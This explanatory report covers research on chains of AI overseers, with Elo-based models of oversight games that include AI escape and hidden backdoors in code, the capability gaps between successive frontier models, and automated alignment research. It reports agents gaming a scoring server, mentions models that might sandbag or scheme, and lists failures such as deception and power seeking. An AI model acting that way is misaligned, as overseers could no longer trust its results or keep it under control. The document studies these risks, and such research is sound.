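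Burns and colleagues wanted to use weak-to-strong training to align the first model that can automate alignment research, which would then work on aligning its successors. They list among the plan's assumptions that the gap between supervisor and model might have to be no more than about ten-thousandfold in effective computing power. Takeoff must also be gradual enough that somewhat superhuman models exist long enough to finish the research. Finally, before training on weak labels, the model must not already have long-term goals that would lead it to deceive its overseers. A model with such goals could learn from the labels what its overseers can't detect.

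## A numerical model of chains of overseers

In Burns and colleagues' chess experiment, three small steps did better than one large one. A developer would also want to know how many steps to take and how likely the whole chain is to succeed. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that estimates both for a chain of overseers, which it calls *nested scalable oversight*. The model treats each stage as a game between an overseer and an opponent that tries to get past it, and the chain succeeds only if the overseers win every game.

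### Elo ratings

Elo ratings come from chess. Each player has a number, and the difference between two players' numbers predicts how often one beats the other:

P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(opponent's rating − overseer's rating)/400</sup>).

Players with equal ratings each win half their games. An overseer rated 200 points below its opponent wins 24 percent of the time, and one rated 400 points below wins 9 percent. Each 400-point increase in a player's rating multiplies its odds of winning by ten. The chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two ratings.

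The formula is an assumption about how skill determines the chance of winning. *Score-Driven Rating System for Sports* (2026) raises the question of whether true winning chances depend on the ratings in this way. For example, a single number per player can't represent an overseer who is good at catching one opponent's tricks but poor at catching another's.

Engels and colleagues had about 15 language models play one another in each game. They gave every model two ratings per game, one as overseer and one as opponent, and chose the ratings that best reproduced the recorded wins. They measured general capability by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' replies.

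### Two plateaus and a slope

The model assumes that skill at a game depends on general capability in three phases. Below some level, a player can't play properly, and small improvements in general capability make no difference. Above that level, the game rating rises linearly with general capability. It stops rising once the player is so good that the game offers nothing more to learn, as in tic-tac-toe. The slope of the middle phase is the number of points the game rating gains for each added point of general capability.

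Engels and colleagues tested this three-phase shape on a counting game. Two players take turns counting up from 1, each saying one to four numbers per turn, and whoever says 21 wins. The first player can always win by saying 1 and then ending later turns on 6, 11, 16 and 21. The models wrote programs to play the game, and their ratings showed all three phases. The weakest models often broke the rules, the middle ones played steadily better as capability rose, and the best ones played perfectly. Among the best models, first players had higher ratings than second players because the second player can't beat perfect play.

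An overseer in the first player's position would be safe from an opponent of any strength. Real oversight tasks may not have a ceiling beyond which extra strength stops helping the opponent, and if they do, nobody knows where it is.

### Four oversight games

The researchers then used four games that resemble oversight more closely.

| Game | How the overseer wins | Overseer's rating as general capability rises | Opponent's rating |
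|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers find the one hidden enemy among them by discussion and voting | Rises faster than the opponent's | Rises |
| Debate | A judge picks the correct side after three rounds of argument | Rises | Almost flat |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer notices that someone has hidden a fault in a program | Almost flat | Rises steeply |
| Wargames | A monitor keeps an AI from escaping from a fictional company for five simulated months | Rises | Mostly flat |

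Engels and colleagues consider an oversight game good if the overseer has an advantage at equal capability and that advantage grows as both sides improve. Debate comes closest in the table, but its flat line for opponents doesn't show that stronger models are no better at deceiving a judge. Both debaters count as the opponent, including the one arguing for the truth, so a stronger model may help the honest side as much as the dishonest one. Judges' ratings rose with capability while debaters' stayed flat on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and on the reading test QuALITY, but both sides' ratings were mostly flat on BoolQ.

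In Backdoor Code, reviewers had the advantage at the capability levels tested. The strongest opponents won at most about half the time against the weakest reviewers. Stronger opponents won more often because more of their altered programs worked as intended, while their faults were no harder to spot. Winning most of the time may not be enough for reviewers, since Engels and colleagues point out that missing fewer than 1 percent of such faults could still be disastrous in critical software.

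Wargames is the furthest from a direct measurement. Another language model narrates the story, determines what each side's plans achieve and judges at the end whether the AI escaped. Planning an escape in a story takes different skills from carrying one out, and the researchers think it is too early to draw conclusions from the high escape rate.

### The case of equal slopes

The formula for a chain is simplest when one general point adds one game point to either role. The *general gap* *G* is the number of general points by which the final system exceeds the first overseer. The *domain gap* *D* is the final system's game rating as opponent minus the first overseer's game rating as overseer. Developers divide *G* into *n* equal stages.

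1. Set the first overseer's game rating to 0. After *j* successful stages, the current overseer is *jG*/*n* general points stronger, so its game rating is *jG*/*n*.
2. The final opponent has a game rating of *D*. The opponent at the current stage is *G* − (*j* + 1)*G*/*n* general points weaker than that, so its game rating is *D* − *G* + (*j* + 1)*G*/*n*.
3. Subtracting the overseer's rating from the opponent's leaves *D* − *G* + *G*/*n*.

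Since *j* has dropped out, every stage is equally hard. The overseer has to win *n* times in a row, so

P(chain succeeds) = [1 + 10<sup>(*D* − *G* + *G*/*n*)/400</sup>]<sup>−*n*</sup>.

The difference *G* − *D* is the overseer's head start, or its advantage in the game over an opponent of the same general capability. The width of each step, *G*/*n*, reduces that head start. Suppose *G* is 800 and *D* is 400, which gives a head start of 400 points. The table and the worked examples after it are calculations from the paper's formula, not experimental results.

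| Stages | General points per stage | Chance of winning one stage, in percent | Chance that the chain succeeds, in percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| 2 | 400 | 50.0 | 25.0 |
| 4 | 200 | 76.0 | 33.3 |
| 8 | 100 | 84.9 | 27.0 |
| 16 | 50 | 88.2 | 13.5 |

A chain of four stages is much better than a single stage, but a chain of 16 is not. Even with very small steps, an overseer with a 400-point head start loses 9 percent of the time to an opponent of equal general capability. Once the steps are small, narrowing them further barely improves the odds at each stage, while every extra stage adds another chance to lose.

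### The cost of a jump or a skipped stage

The same numbers show what happens when a developer can't divide the 800 points evenly.

| Width of each step, in general points | What happened | Chance that the chain succeeds, in percent |
|---|---|---|
| 200, 200, 200, 200 | The plan | 33.3 |
| 200, 200, 400 | One intermediate system is missing | 28.9 |
| 100, 100, 100, 500 | Still four stages, but one is a jump | 22.0 |
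| 200, 600 | Two intermediate systems in a row are missing | 18.3 |

With equal slopes, equal steps are best for any given number of stages, because widening one step by 100 points lowers the chain's success rate more than narrowing another by 100 points raises it. A large step also limits the whole chain. The overseer wins a 600-point stage 24 percent of the time, so the chain can't succeed more often than that, however the developer divides the other 200 points.

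Skipping a stage can also help. If a developer merged two of eight planned 100-point stages, the chance of success would rise from 27.0 to 28.5 percent, because eight stages were too many. Fewer stages also leave more calendar time for each.

### When a chain doesn't help

If *D* is at least as large as *G*, the overseer has no head start, and a single stage is best. An opponent of equal general capability then wins at least half the time, so the overseer has less than an even chance against a slightly stronger one, however small the step. Adding stages therefore adds games that the overseer will probably lose. With both gaps at 800 points, one stage succeeds 1.0 percent of the time, two stages 0.8 percent and four stages 0.3 percent.

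At the other extreme are games that strongly favor the overseer. Failures are then so rare that the chain's chance of failing is almost exactly the sum of the stages' chances, or *n* × 10<sup>(*D* − *G* + *G*/*n*)/400</sup>. This is smallest when

*n*\* = *G* ln(10)/400,

where ln(10) is about 2.3. The best step is then about 174 points wide, whatever the total gap. For *G* = 800 the formula gives 4.6, so a developer would choose five stages. With *D* = −800, meaning that even the final system is far worse at the game than the first overseer, five stages reduce the risk of failure from about 1 percent to 0.13 percent.

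In the paper's model, a larger general gap counterintuitively makes oversight easier if *D* stays the same. A system that is further ahead in general but no better at the game is weaker at the game relative to its general ability, which increases the overseer's head start. But a generally stronger system will usually also be a better opponent in any given game. If the head start stays at 400 points and developers always choose the best number of stages, success falls from 58 percent at a general gap of 400 points to 33 percent at 800 and 11 percent at 1,600.

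Engels and colleagues compare AI oversight with safety standards for other dangerous technologies. American regulators require nuclear reactors to have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year. Under the equal-slope formula, a chain across 400 general points needs a head start of about 1,900 points to fail less than once in 10,000 attempts.

### When one side improves faster

When the slopes are unequal, some stages are harder than others. Three example chains each cover 800 general points in four stages. In each chain, the first overseer starts 200 game points above its first opponent and wins the first stage 76 percent of the time. Each general point adds one game point to the overseer, but the opponents' slopes differ.

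| Game points the opponent gains per general point | Chance of winning each stage in turn, in percent | Chance that the chain succeeds, in percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 76, 85, 91, 95 | 56 |
| 1 | 76, 76, 76, 76 | 33 |
| 1.5 | 76, 64, 50, 36 | 9 |

These chains look the same at the first stage, so early success is weak evidence about later stages. A developer would have to measure both slopes across several generations of models and hope that they stay the same. Backdoor Code resembles the bottom row, because its reviewers start with an advantage but its opponents improve faster. Engels and colleagues found that two stages were best for Backdoor Code over a limited range of gaps, and that a single stage was best again beyond that range.

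### Estimates for a 400-point gap

The researchers extended the fitted lines for each game and calculated the best number of stages. For a general gap of 400 points, the published abstract of *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS gives these chances of success:

| Game | Chance that the chain succeeds, in percent |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7 |
| Mafia | 13.5 |
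| Backdoor Code | 10.0 |
| Wargames | 9.4 |

Another version of the paper gives slightly different figures, from 9.8 percent for Wargames to 51.4 percent for Debate. The success rate falls further as the gap widens, and the researchers' forum post, *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, puts it close to zero at around 1,000 points.

The result for Debate looks much better than the others mostly because a judge has only two sides to choose from. A single random guess in place of the whole chain would be right 50 percent of the time, and the estimate is only 1.7 points higher. The debate experiments described earlier report judges' accuracy instead of Elo ratings, so their percentages aren't comparable with these.

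All four figures are extrapolations. The models' general ratings ran from 1103 to 1377, a range of 274 points, so no overseer faced an opponent 400 points above it. This matters a great deal in Backdoor Code, where reviewers won about half the time in even the least favorable pairings. The 10 percent chance of success there must come from extending the opponents' steep line past the strongest model tested. The calculation also assumes that no rating reaches its upper plateau. If opponents reached theirs before reviewers did, the true chance of success would be higher.

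Wargames has the lowest estimate even though its slopes favor the overseer, because its monitors start so far behind that their steeper line doesn't make up the difference within 400 points. How often a developer would face a gap of this size depends on how far apart successive models are.

### What the model leaves out

The opponents in these games were ordinary chat models prompted to deceive. Many belonged to companies that don't allow outsiders to retrain them to deceive, and Engels and colleagues say that prompting may understate what a truly hostile system could do. Prompted opponents also try to win every game. A system that behaves well until it is sure of success, as in Yudkowsky's example, would give its overseers a record of easy wins, which would be little evidence of how they would do once it tried to win.

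Chatbot Arena ratings are a doubtful measure of general capability because voters reward replies they like. In the counting game, some models played worse than expected from their Arena ratings, and the researchers suspect that those models were good at pleasing people without being more intelligent. The same 400-point gap could be easier to oversee than it looks if later models gain rating points mainly through style, or harder if they get better at deception that voters never see.

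The model also has no step for making a beaten opponent trustworthy. An opponent that loses a game simply becomes an overseer that works honestly and at full strength. But finding a fault that a system hid in a program doesn't make the system honest. A developer would still have to retrain it and check that the retraining worked. The experiments covered only single stages, so they didn't test whether a system that had passed one stage would be a good overseer in the next.

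Multiplying the stages' chances of success assumes that their outcomes are independent. In the example with four stages, each with a 76 percent chance of success, the chain then has a 33 percent chance. If all four stages always succeeded or failed together, the chain would succeed 76 percent of the time. If no two stages ever failed together, it would succeed only 4 percent of the time. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that dependence between stages could make errors build up or shrink.

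The model also assumes that one lost game ends the chain. This is reasonable if the system escapes or becomes the next overseer without anyone noticing. But if people notice half of the failures in time and can repeat those stages once, with the same odds, the four-stage chain succeeds 52 percent of the time instead of 33. This improvement is larger than any from changing the number of stages between two and eight. Repeating a stage takes time, however, so a developer whose next system is already due may not be able to do it.

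In this model, the chance of winning doesn't depend on how long an overseer has to check a system. Engels and colleagues consider time only when they imagine developers running a whole chain repeatedly. If each run fails with probability *p* and a failure is permanent, the chance that developers are still in control after *k* runs is (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. With *p* at 10 percent, this chance falls below one-half after seven runs, which take seven years at one run a year or seven months at one a month. Shorter cycles would probably also raise *p*, because they leave less time for checking, but the formula treats *p* as independent of cycle length.

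### Replies and later work

The only comment on the forum post asked whether debate is limited by how well aligned the judge model is and how well it resists deception. The ratings partly account for this, since a judge that falls for false arguments gets a low rating. They don't account for a judge that recognizes the truth but reports something else. That matters in a chain, where every judge after the first is a system that people recently distrusted.

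Later papers on oversight, including those by Recchia and colleagues and by Overman and Bayati, cite the work as research on how oversight changes with the capability gap, but they don't rerun the games. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) wanted to measure how much effort it takes to keep a given fault below a fixed level as models grow, and he counts the earlier work among the closest to that goal.

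Canale's results suggest caution about extending straight-line fits from smaller models to larger ones. He fine-tuned open models with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters until they met fixed targets. Over the whole range, the computation needed to correct risky stated dispositions grew about as fast as the square root of model size, but among the larger models it grew almost in proportion to size. He also proved that if the total effort is a sum of parts that grow at different fixed rates, measurements on small models underestimate how fast it will grow for large ones, because the fastest-growing part eventually dominates. These results concern training effort, not the chance of winning a game, so they don't refute the Elo model. But the four-game estimates also depend on a slope measured on weaker models staying the same for stronger ones.

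Engels and colleagues propose repeating their measurements on RLHF and other methods that developers use. They would then use the probability of failure to estimate the chance of losing control of a superintelligent system. They call this chance the *Compton constant*, after the physicist Arthur Compton, who is said to have estimated the risk that the first nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere. Max Tegmark, a co-author, has already put the risk from a superintelligent system at 90 percent, according to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*, but results from the four games can't support a figure like that. The paper leaves open whether scalable oversight will work in the real world, because nobody has measured the slopes and starting points for the methods that developers would rely on.

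## How large the steps between successive frontier models have been

How often a developer would face a wide gap in an overseer chain depends on how far apart successive models are in capability. Evaluators have published scores for well over a hundred models on common tests since 2023. Most new top-scoring models have been only slightly ahead of the model they replaced on a broad index, though some have been far ahead on single tasks.

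### What the index combines

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score per model. It used nearly 40 benchmarks at launch, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index*, and more than 50 in November 2026, according to Globaia, a website that charts the index. Few models have been tested on every benchmark, so the index estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together, using models tested on several of the same benchmarks. A model needs at least four results to get a score.

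Epoch AI set the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful. When the index came out, a gain of five points roughly matched a doubling of the *time horizon* measured by METR, an evaluation organization. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need.

### Seventeen records

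The table lists each new record in one edition of the index, from Epoch AI's published scores. The steps are calculated before rounding.

| Model | Release | Score | Step, in points | Days since the last record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | – | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 | 0.3 | 352 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.6 | 1.1 | 40 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | 1.2 | 34 |
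| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | 1.2 | 38 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 6.6 | 84 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 6.0 | 96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.6 | 2.0 | 104 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 2.4 | 16 |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | 147.5 | 0.5 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 2.5 | 58 |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 150.3 | 0.3 | 61 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 2.8 | 42 |
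| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 2.0 | 23 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 156.2 | 1.2 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 2.3 | 28 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 3.2 | 49 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 0.8 | 47 |

The average step is 2.1 points. If a five-point rise still corresponds to a doubling of the time horizon, an average step lengthens it by about a third. The two largest steps came with OpenAI's first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These two steps make up about a third of the total rise, and the average without them is 1.6 points. OpenAI released o1-preview, which scored 135.8, on the same day as o1-mini.

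Whether those steps count as jumps depends on the trend used for comparison. Non-reasoning models improved by about 6 points a year, so o1-mini brought more than a year of progress at that rate in 12 weeks. Since then the record has risen by about 14 points a year in a fairly straight line. A forecaster who knew only the earlier trend would have called o1-mini a discontinuity, but in 2026 it looks like the start of a steeper trend.

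The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for o1-mini runs from 133.0 to 138.0, so its lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet may have been only 3 points. The intervals for GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5 overlap almost completely, so the change of leader between them could be noise.

GPT-4 led for about a year, and o1 had the next longest lead, at just over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* puts the median lead at about seven weeks and counts 17 changes of leader after February 2024. In eight of those changes, OpenAI overtook its own model.

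Later scores come from other editions, so they can't be added to the table. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, got 167. Globaia shows Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 in November, but it also shows GPT-4 at 122 instead of 126. Subtracting 167 from 174 therefore doesn't give the size of the latest step. Globaia describes a jump in November but leaves open whether it was a one-off.

### One company's own models

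A laboratory that builds a chain of overseers would probably use its own earlier models, and the steps between those have been larger than the steps between successive record holders. From Claude 3 Opus to Claude Fable 5, the best score of any public Anthropic model on the same edition of the index rose 11 times, about once every 11 weeks, by an average of 3.3 points. The largest step was 7.5 points, to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025.

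Claude Fable 5 raised the overall record by less than a point because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro was already close. Fable 5 was 4.8 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released 12 days earlier. Training a new model, checking it and learning to trust it took Anthropic longer than those 12 days. The company had announced a related model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April, and partners were already using that model. The time between releases is therefore a poor measure of how long a developer had to study one model before the next.

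Index points don't convert into the Chatbot Arena ratings that Engels and colleagues used, so we can't tell from this record how many generations make up the 400-point gap in their estimates. A much narrower leaderboard gives a very rough idea. EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 led Claude Sonnet 5.5 by 67 points and Claude Opus 5.5 by 69 on 55 tasks in building interactive 3D scenes. Six such leads would add up to about 400 points, but skill at building scenes may have little to do with oversight.

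### Jumps on single tasks

APEX-SWE is a software engineering benchmark from Mercor. According to Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026), Claude Fable 5 solved 65.5 percent of the tasks on the first attempt, compared with 45.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8. This was the largest jump Mercor had recorded between consecutive frontier releases. Three other recent models had scored about 41 percent. The four earlier models span almost three points on the ECI, but their APEX-SWE scores were only about four percentage points apart.

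Scores on ARC-AGI-3 have risen even faster. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes it as a test of how efficiently agents learn unfamiliar interactive environments. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a score of 0.5 percent for the best frontier model in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16 percent in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 percent in September. These scores use the foundation's Standard harness, the common software through which each model plays. With a second harness that included memory-management features designed by OpenAI, Astra scored 99.9 percent on the same day. A developer can thus widen a capability gap by giving an existing model better software, without training a new one.

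Steady progress on an index is compatible with leaps like these, partly because scores on a single test don't rise at a constant rate. The ECI assumes that they follow an S-shaped curve on each benchmark. On a fairly steep curve where a model at 160 points solves half the problems, models at 154, 156 and 158 would solve about 5, 12 and 27 percent. Each step is two ECI points, but the last raises the score more than three times as much as the first.

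Long tasks have a similar effect. The UK AI Security Institute tests models on a simulated network that takes 32 steps to attack. If a model had a 90 percent chance of success at every step and couldn't retry, it would complete the attack 3 percent of the time. At 95 percent per step it would succeed 19 percent of the time, and at 99 percent, 72 percent of the time. An evaluator who recorded only completed attacks would see almost no successes and then a sudden rise.

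Averaging can also hide a gain confined to one skill. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 percent at controlling a simulated two-armed robot, up from 27.6 percent for Fable 5.1, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. On a coding benchmark, the score rose from 56.3 to 69.9 percent. The robot gain alone would add only three-quarters of a point to a plain average of 50 tests.

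Such gains can have effects outside tests. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 organizations disclosed around 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Claude Mythos Preview. The timing suggests but doesn't prove that AI was finding these vulnerabilities.

### What time horizons add

METR's time horizons also point to fast but fairly regular growth. Globaia puts their doubling time since 2023 at 129 days. That agrees well with the index, which rises 14 points a year. At five points per doubling, this is one doubling about every 130 days.

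METR's time-horizon estimates are too imprecise to measure a single step between successive frontier models. In March 2026 METR corrected its statistical model, which lowered recent estimates by up to 20 percent. If time horizons double every 129 days, a typical seven-week lead corresponds to a gain of about 30 percent, so the largest corrections were nearly as large as the gap between one leader and the next. METR also considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models passed that point in spring 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

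The 50 percent success rate is a low bar for an overseer. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours for a 50 percent success rate, but only 1 hour 10 minutes for 80 percent.

Models' ability at everyday work may lag behind their benchmark scores, so the steps between models may be smaller in useful ability than in scores. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks favor clear-cut tasks and that growth on real tasks was much slower in OpenAI's internal data between June and October 2026. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard for an employee, including the two at the top of the ECI. In a chain, the new system may be less capable than its score suggests, which helps oversight, but the model overseeing it may be too, which hurts.

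### Internal models and a faster pace

Public scores also leave out models that developers have not released. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on data about several of these, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Its main estimate, as reported in the blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, measured on the company's version of the ECI (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). The rate rose from about 15 points a year to about 29.

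At 29 points a year, a new model every 11 weeks would be about 6 points ahead of the last one. Keeping the steps near 3 points would require a new model every five or six weeks. Anthropic seems to be training models at roughly that pace. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models whose training ended in July, in August to September, and in September to October 2026.

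Evaluators disagree about whether this is a faster trend or a single jump. According to the same blog post, one can argue from public models alone that there was a step up at Claude Mythos and no other change of pace, but the internal models make that hard to defend. Adding other companies' models lowers METR's estimate from 1.9 to 1.4, which may mean that Anthropic was catching up with its rivals or that the rivals' earlier models were better tuned to the benchmarks. A single jump would strain only one stage of an overseer chain, while a faster trend would strain every stage from then on.

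The public also sees these models late. Anthropic already had the next model by 9 November, the date of its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). According to *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a post on the safety report for that release, Mythos 5.2 is a variant of the middle model of the three, and METR had tested an early version that was stronger at AI research than the one customers received.

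### The gap that public scores miss

An overseer chain depends on how well the new system can mislead its overseer and how well the overseer can notice. The ECI gives each model one number, based on how often it solves problems correctly, so it can't show when one of these skills outpaces the other, as in Engels and colleagues' Backdoor Code game. If a two-point step on the index raised an evenly matched opponent's rating by 150 points and left the reviewer's unchanged, the reviewer's chance of winning would fall from 50 to 30 percent. If the same two-point step also raised the reviewer's rating by 150 points, the chance would stay at 50 percent.

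Even as measures of problem-solving, the scores are flawed in ways that matter for oversight. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can optimize for particular benchmarks, which makes some models look more capable than they are. Safeguards can make a model look less capable. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Claude Fable 5 refused some questions or passed them to Claude Opus 4.8, which happened on roughly 8 percent of the tasks in one composite index. A model could also answer badly on purpose to seem harmless, and its low score would make the capability gap look narrower than it was.

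Small steps between models are also not very reassuring if people are still the overseers. In the 39 months from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5, the record rose by 36 points, and unaided human reviewers did not improve nearly as fast. The gap between overseer and model is two or three points only if people can trust the previous model to do the checking. To measure that gap directly, evaluators could have each new model try to hide faults from its predecessor, count how many the predecessor catches, and repeat the test over several generations.

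## Handing alignment research to AI systems

Someone has to devise and run such tests for every new model, and developers hope that AI systems will do more and more of this work. In the most ambitious version, an AI system as good at alignment research as the best people would work out how to align its successors. Burns and colleagues also had this version in mind. The post *Could we automate AI alignment research?* gives two reasons for wanting such an AI researcher. Human researchers might never learn how to align superintelligent AI, or they might learn only after someone has built it.

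### OpenAI's Superalignment program

OpenAI adopted this plan in July 2023, when it announced its Superalignment team, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the alignment researcher Jan Leike. The team aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI within four years, and OpenAI promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had already secured. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human level, then run it at very large scale to align stronger systems. Burns and colleagues' work on weak-to-strong generalization came out of this program.

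The program lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work to other groups. Leike said publicly that safety had lost out to new products and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. The team never reached the stage of building its automated researcher, so its end isn't evidence about whether the plan is technically feasible.

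Leike had earlier called an aligned, human-level AI researcher a "minimum viable product" for alignment. Carlsmith (2025) argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that this is a better first target than superintelligence. It is no harder to build, since anyone able to build an aligned superintelligence could also build such a researcher. The researcher can then speed up the remaining alignment work.

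### A chain in which each system does the research for the next

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, set out the plan in detail in order to criticize it. They work at the UK AI Security Institute. In their version, developers go through these steps:

1. They build Agent 0 and confirm that it isn't *scheming*, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective.
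2. Many copies of Agent 0 work with people on techniques for aligning Agent 1.
3. The people and agents combine their evidence into an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of the probability that Agent 1 isn't scheming.
4. If the estimate is good enough, developers deploy Agent 1, which joins the research on Agent 2.

This is an overseer chain with one stage per agent, and people do a smaller share of the work at each successive stage. In amplification and debate, people design the oversight method and AI systems take part in it. Here the AI systems also design the method, test it and, in later stages, write the argument that it worked.

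The plan assumes that each agent is only a little more capable than the last, so that Agent *N* can do the research needed to align Agent *N*+1. But a second gap, between the agents' research and the people who have to decide whether to believe it, can widen at every stage even if the gap between successive agents stays the same. Bowkis and colleagues add that if Agent *N*+1 will also do alignment research, the assessment has to estimate whether people will be able to evaluate its work well enough to judge Agent *N*+2.

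### Nine agents and one score

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) tested nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 on a real research problem, weak-to-strong training itself. Leike, by then at Anthropic, was one of the researchers. A Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters supervised one with 4 billion. The student had to learn which of two chat replies people prefer, the kind of task on which weak supervision had worked worst in 2023. The agents were scored on PGR, the share of the performance gap between the supervisor and a fully supervised student that training closes.

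Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four known methods, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents then proposed ideas, ran experiments, shared findings on a forum and sent their predictions to a server that scored them. After five days and 800 agent-hours, their best method reached a PGR of 0.97. The effort cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

The conditions favored the agents. They started with the researchers' code and had far more working time than the 112 hours two people would have put in at eight hours a day. They could also submit as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this let the agents use the test data to choose between methods, so 0.97 is probably higher than the same method would score on new data.

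The methods were mostly understandable. One, with a PGR of 0.68, trained the student first on the half of the examples that the supervisor was most confident about, then on all the examples in smaller steps. Another, with a PGR of 0.78, used the supervisor's confidence and the student's own predictions to estimate how likely each label was to be wrong, corrected the labels and repeated the process. The researchers could understand and verify such methods in far less time than it would have taken to invent them.

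Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports how two of the best methods did on other tasks. The first reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, where people's best result was about half that. The second reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. It relied on the student's guesses before training, which were much poorer for code.

Wen and colleagues then tried the label-correcting method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The score rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect the trial was at fault, because they tested only one simple way of reading the model's preferences. But they found that the agents' ideas tended to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents worked with. In an overseer chain, agents would probably run most of their experiments on small or older models,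 and the methods would then have to work on the next large one.

The agents also raised their scores in ways that had nothing to do with weak supervision. Some found patterns in the data that revealed the answers, and some kept the best-scoring of many random runs. Others used the server's feedback to work out correct answers, or ran programs that the student was supposed to judge by reading. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extreme, such as ten submissions in hundreds of hours. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught, and Wen and colleagues recommend testing any method that agents discover on entirely separate data.

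### Ten alignment failures

A follow-up in August 2026 replaced the single score with ten kinds of bad behavior. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, assigned five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to each failure. The agents trained small open models of roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. One attempt went as follows:

1. An agent read a survey of earlier research and the results so far, chose a method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any score.
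2. A monitoring model read the code and rejected it if it used test data or copied the behavior of a stronger model.
3. The agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
4. A separate program scored the model on three to five safety benchmarks and disqualified it if its general abilities had clearly declined.

The agents repeated this for up to 48 hours. The score for each benchmark was the share of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one that the method closed. Chen and colleagues combined these scores with a geometric mean, which lowers the overall score when progress is uneven and makes it zero if a method achieves nothing on one benchmark. For example, a method that closes 80, 80 and 10 percent of the gap on three benchmarks scores 40 percent, although the ordinary average is 57.

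| Failure | What the model does | Gap closed by the best method, in percent |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96 |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure | 82 |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the material it is processing | 79 |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67 |
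| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group determine what it writes | 60 |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information where it shouldn't | 57 |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for a needless advantage | 41 |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40 |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39 |
| Sycophancy | Gives up the truth to agree with the user | 26 |

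For every failure, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods selected for further tests still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They also reduced the bad behavior in nearly all the conversations staged by Petri, an automated auditing tool. When agents optimized only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over, so the result depends on people having built several good tests for each failure.

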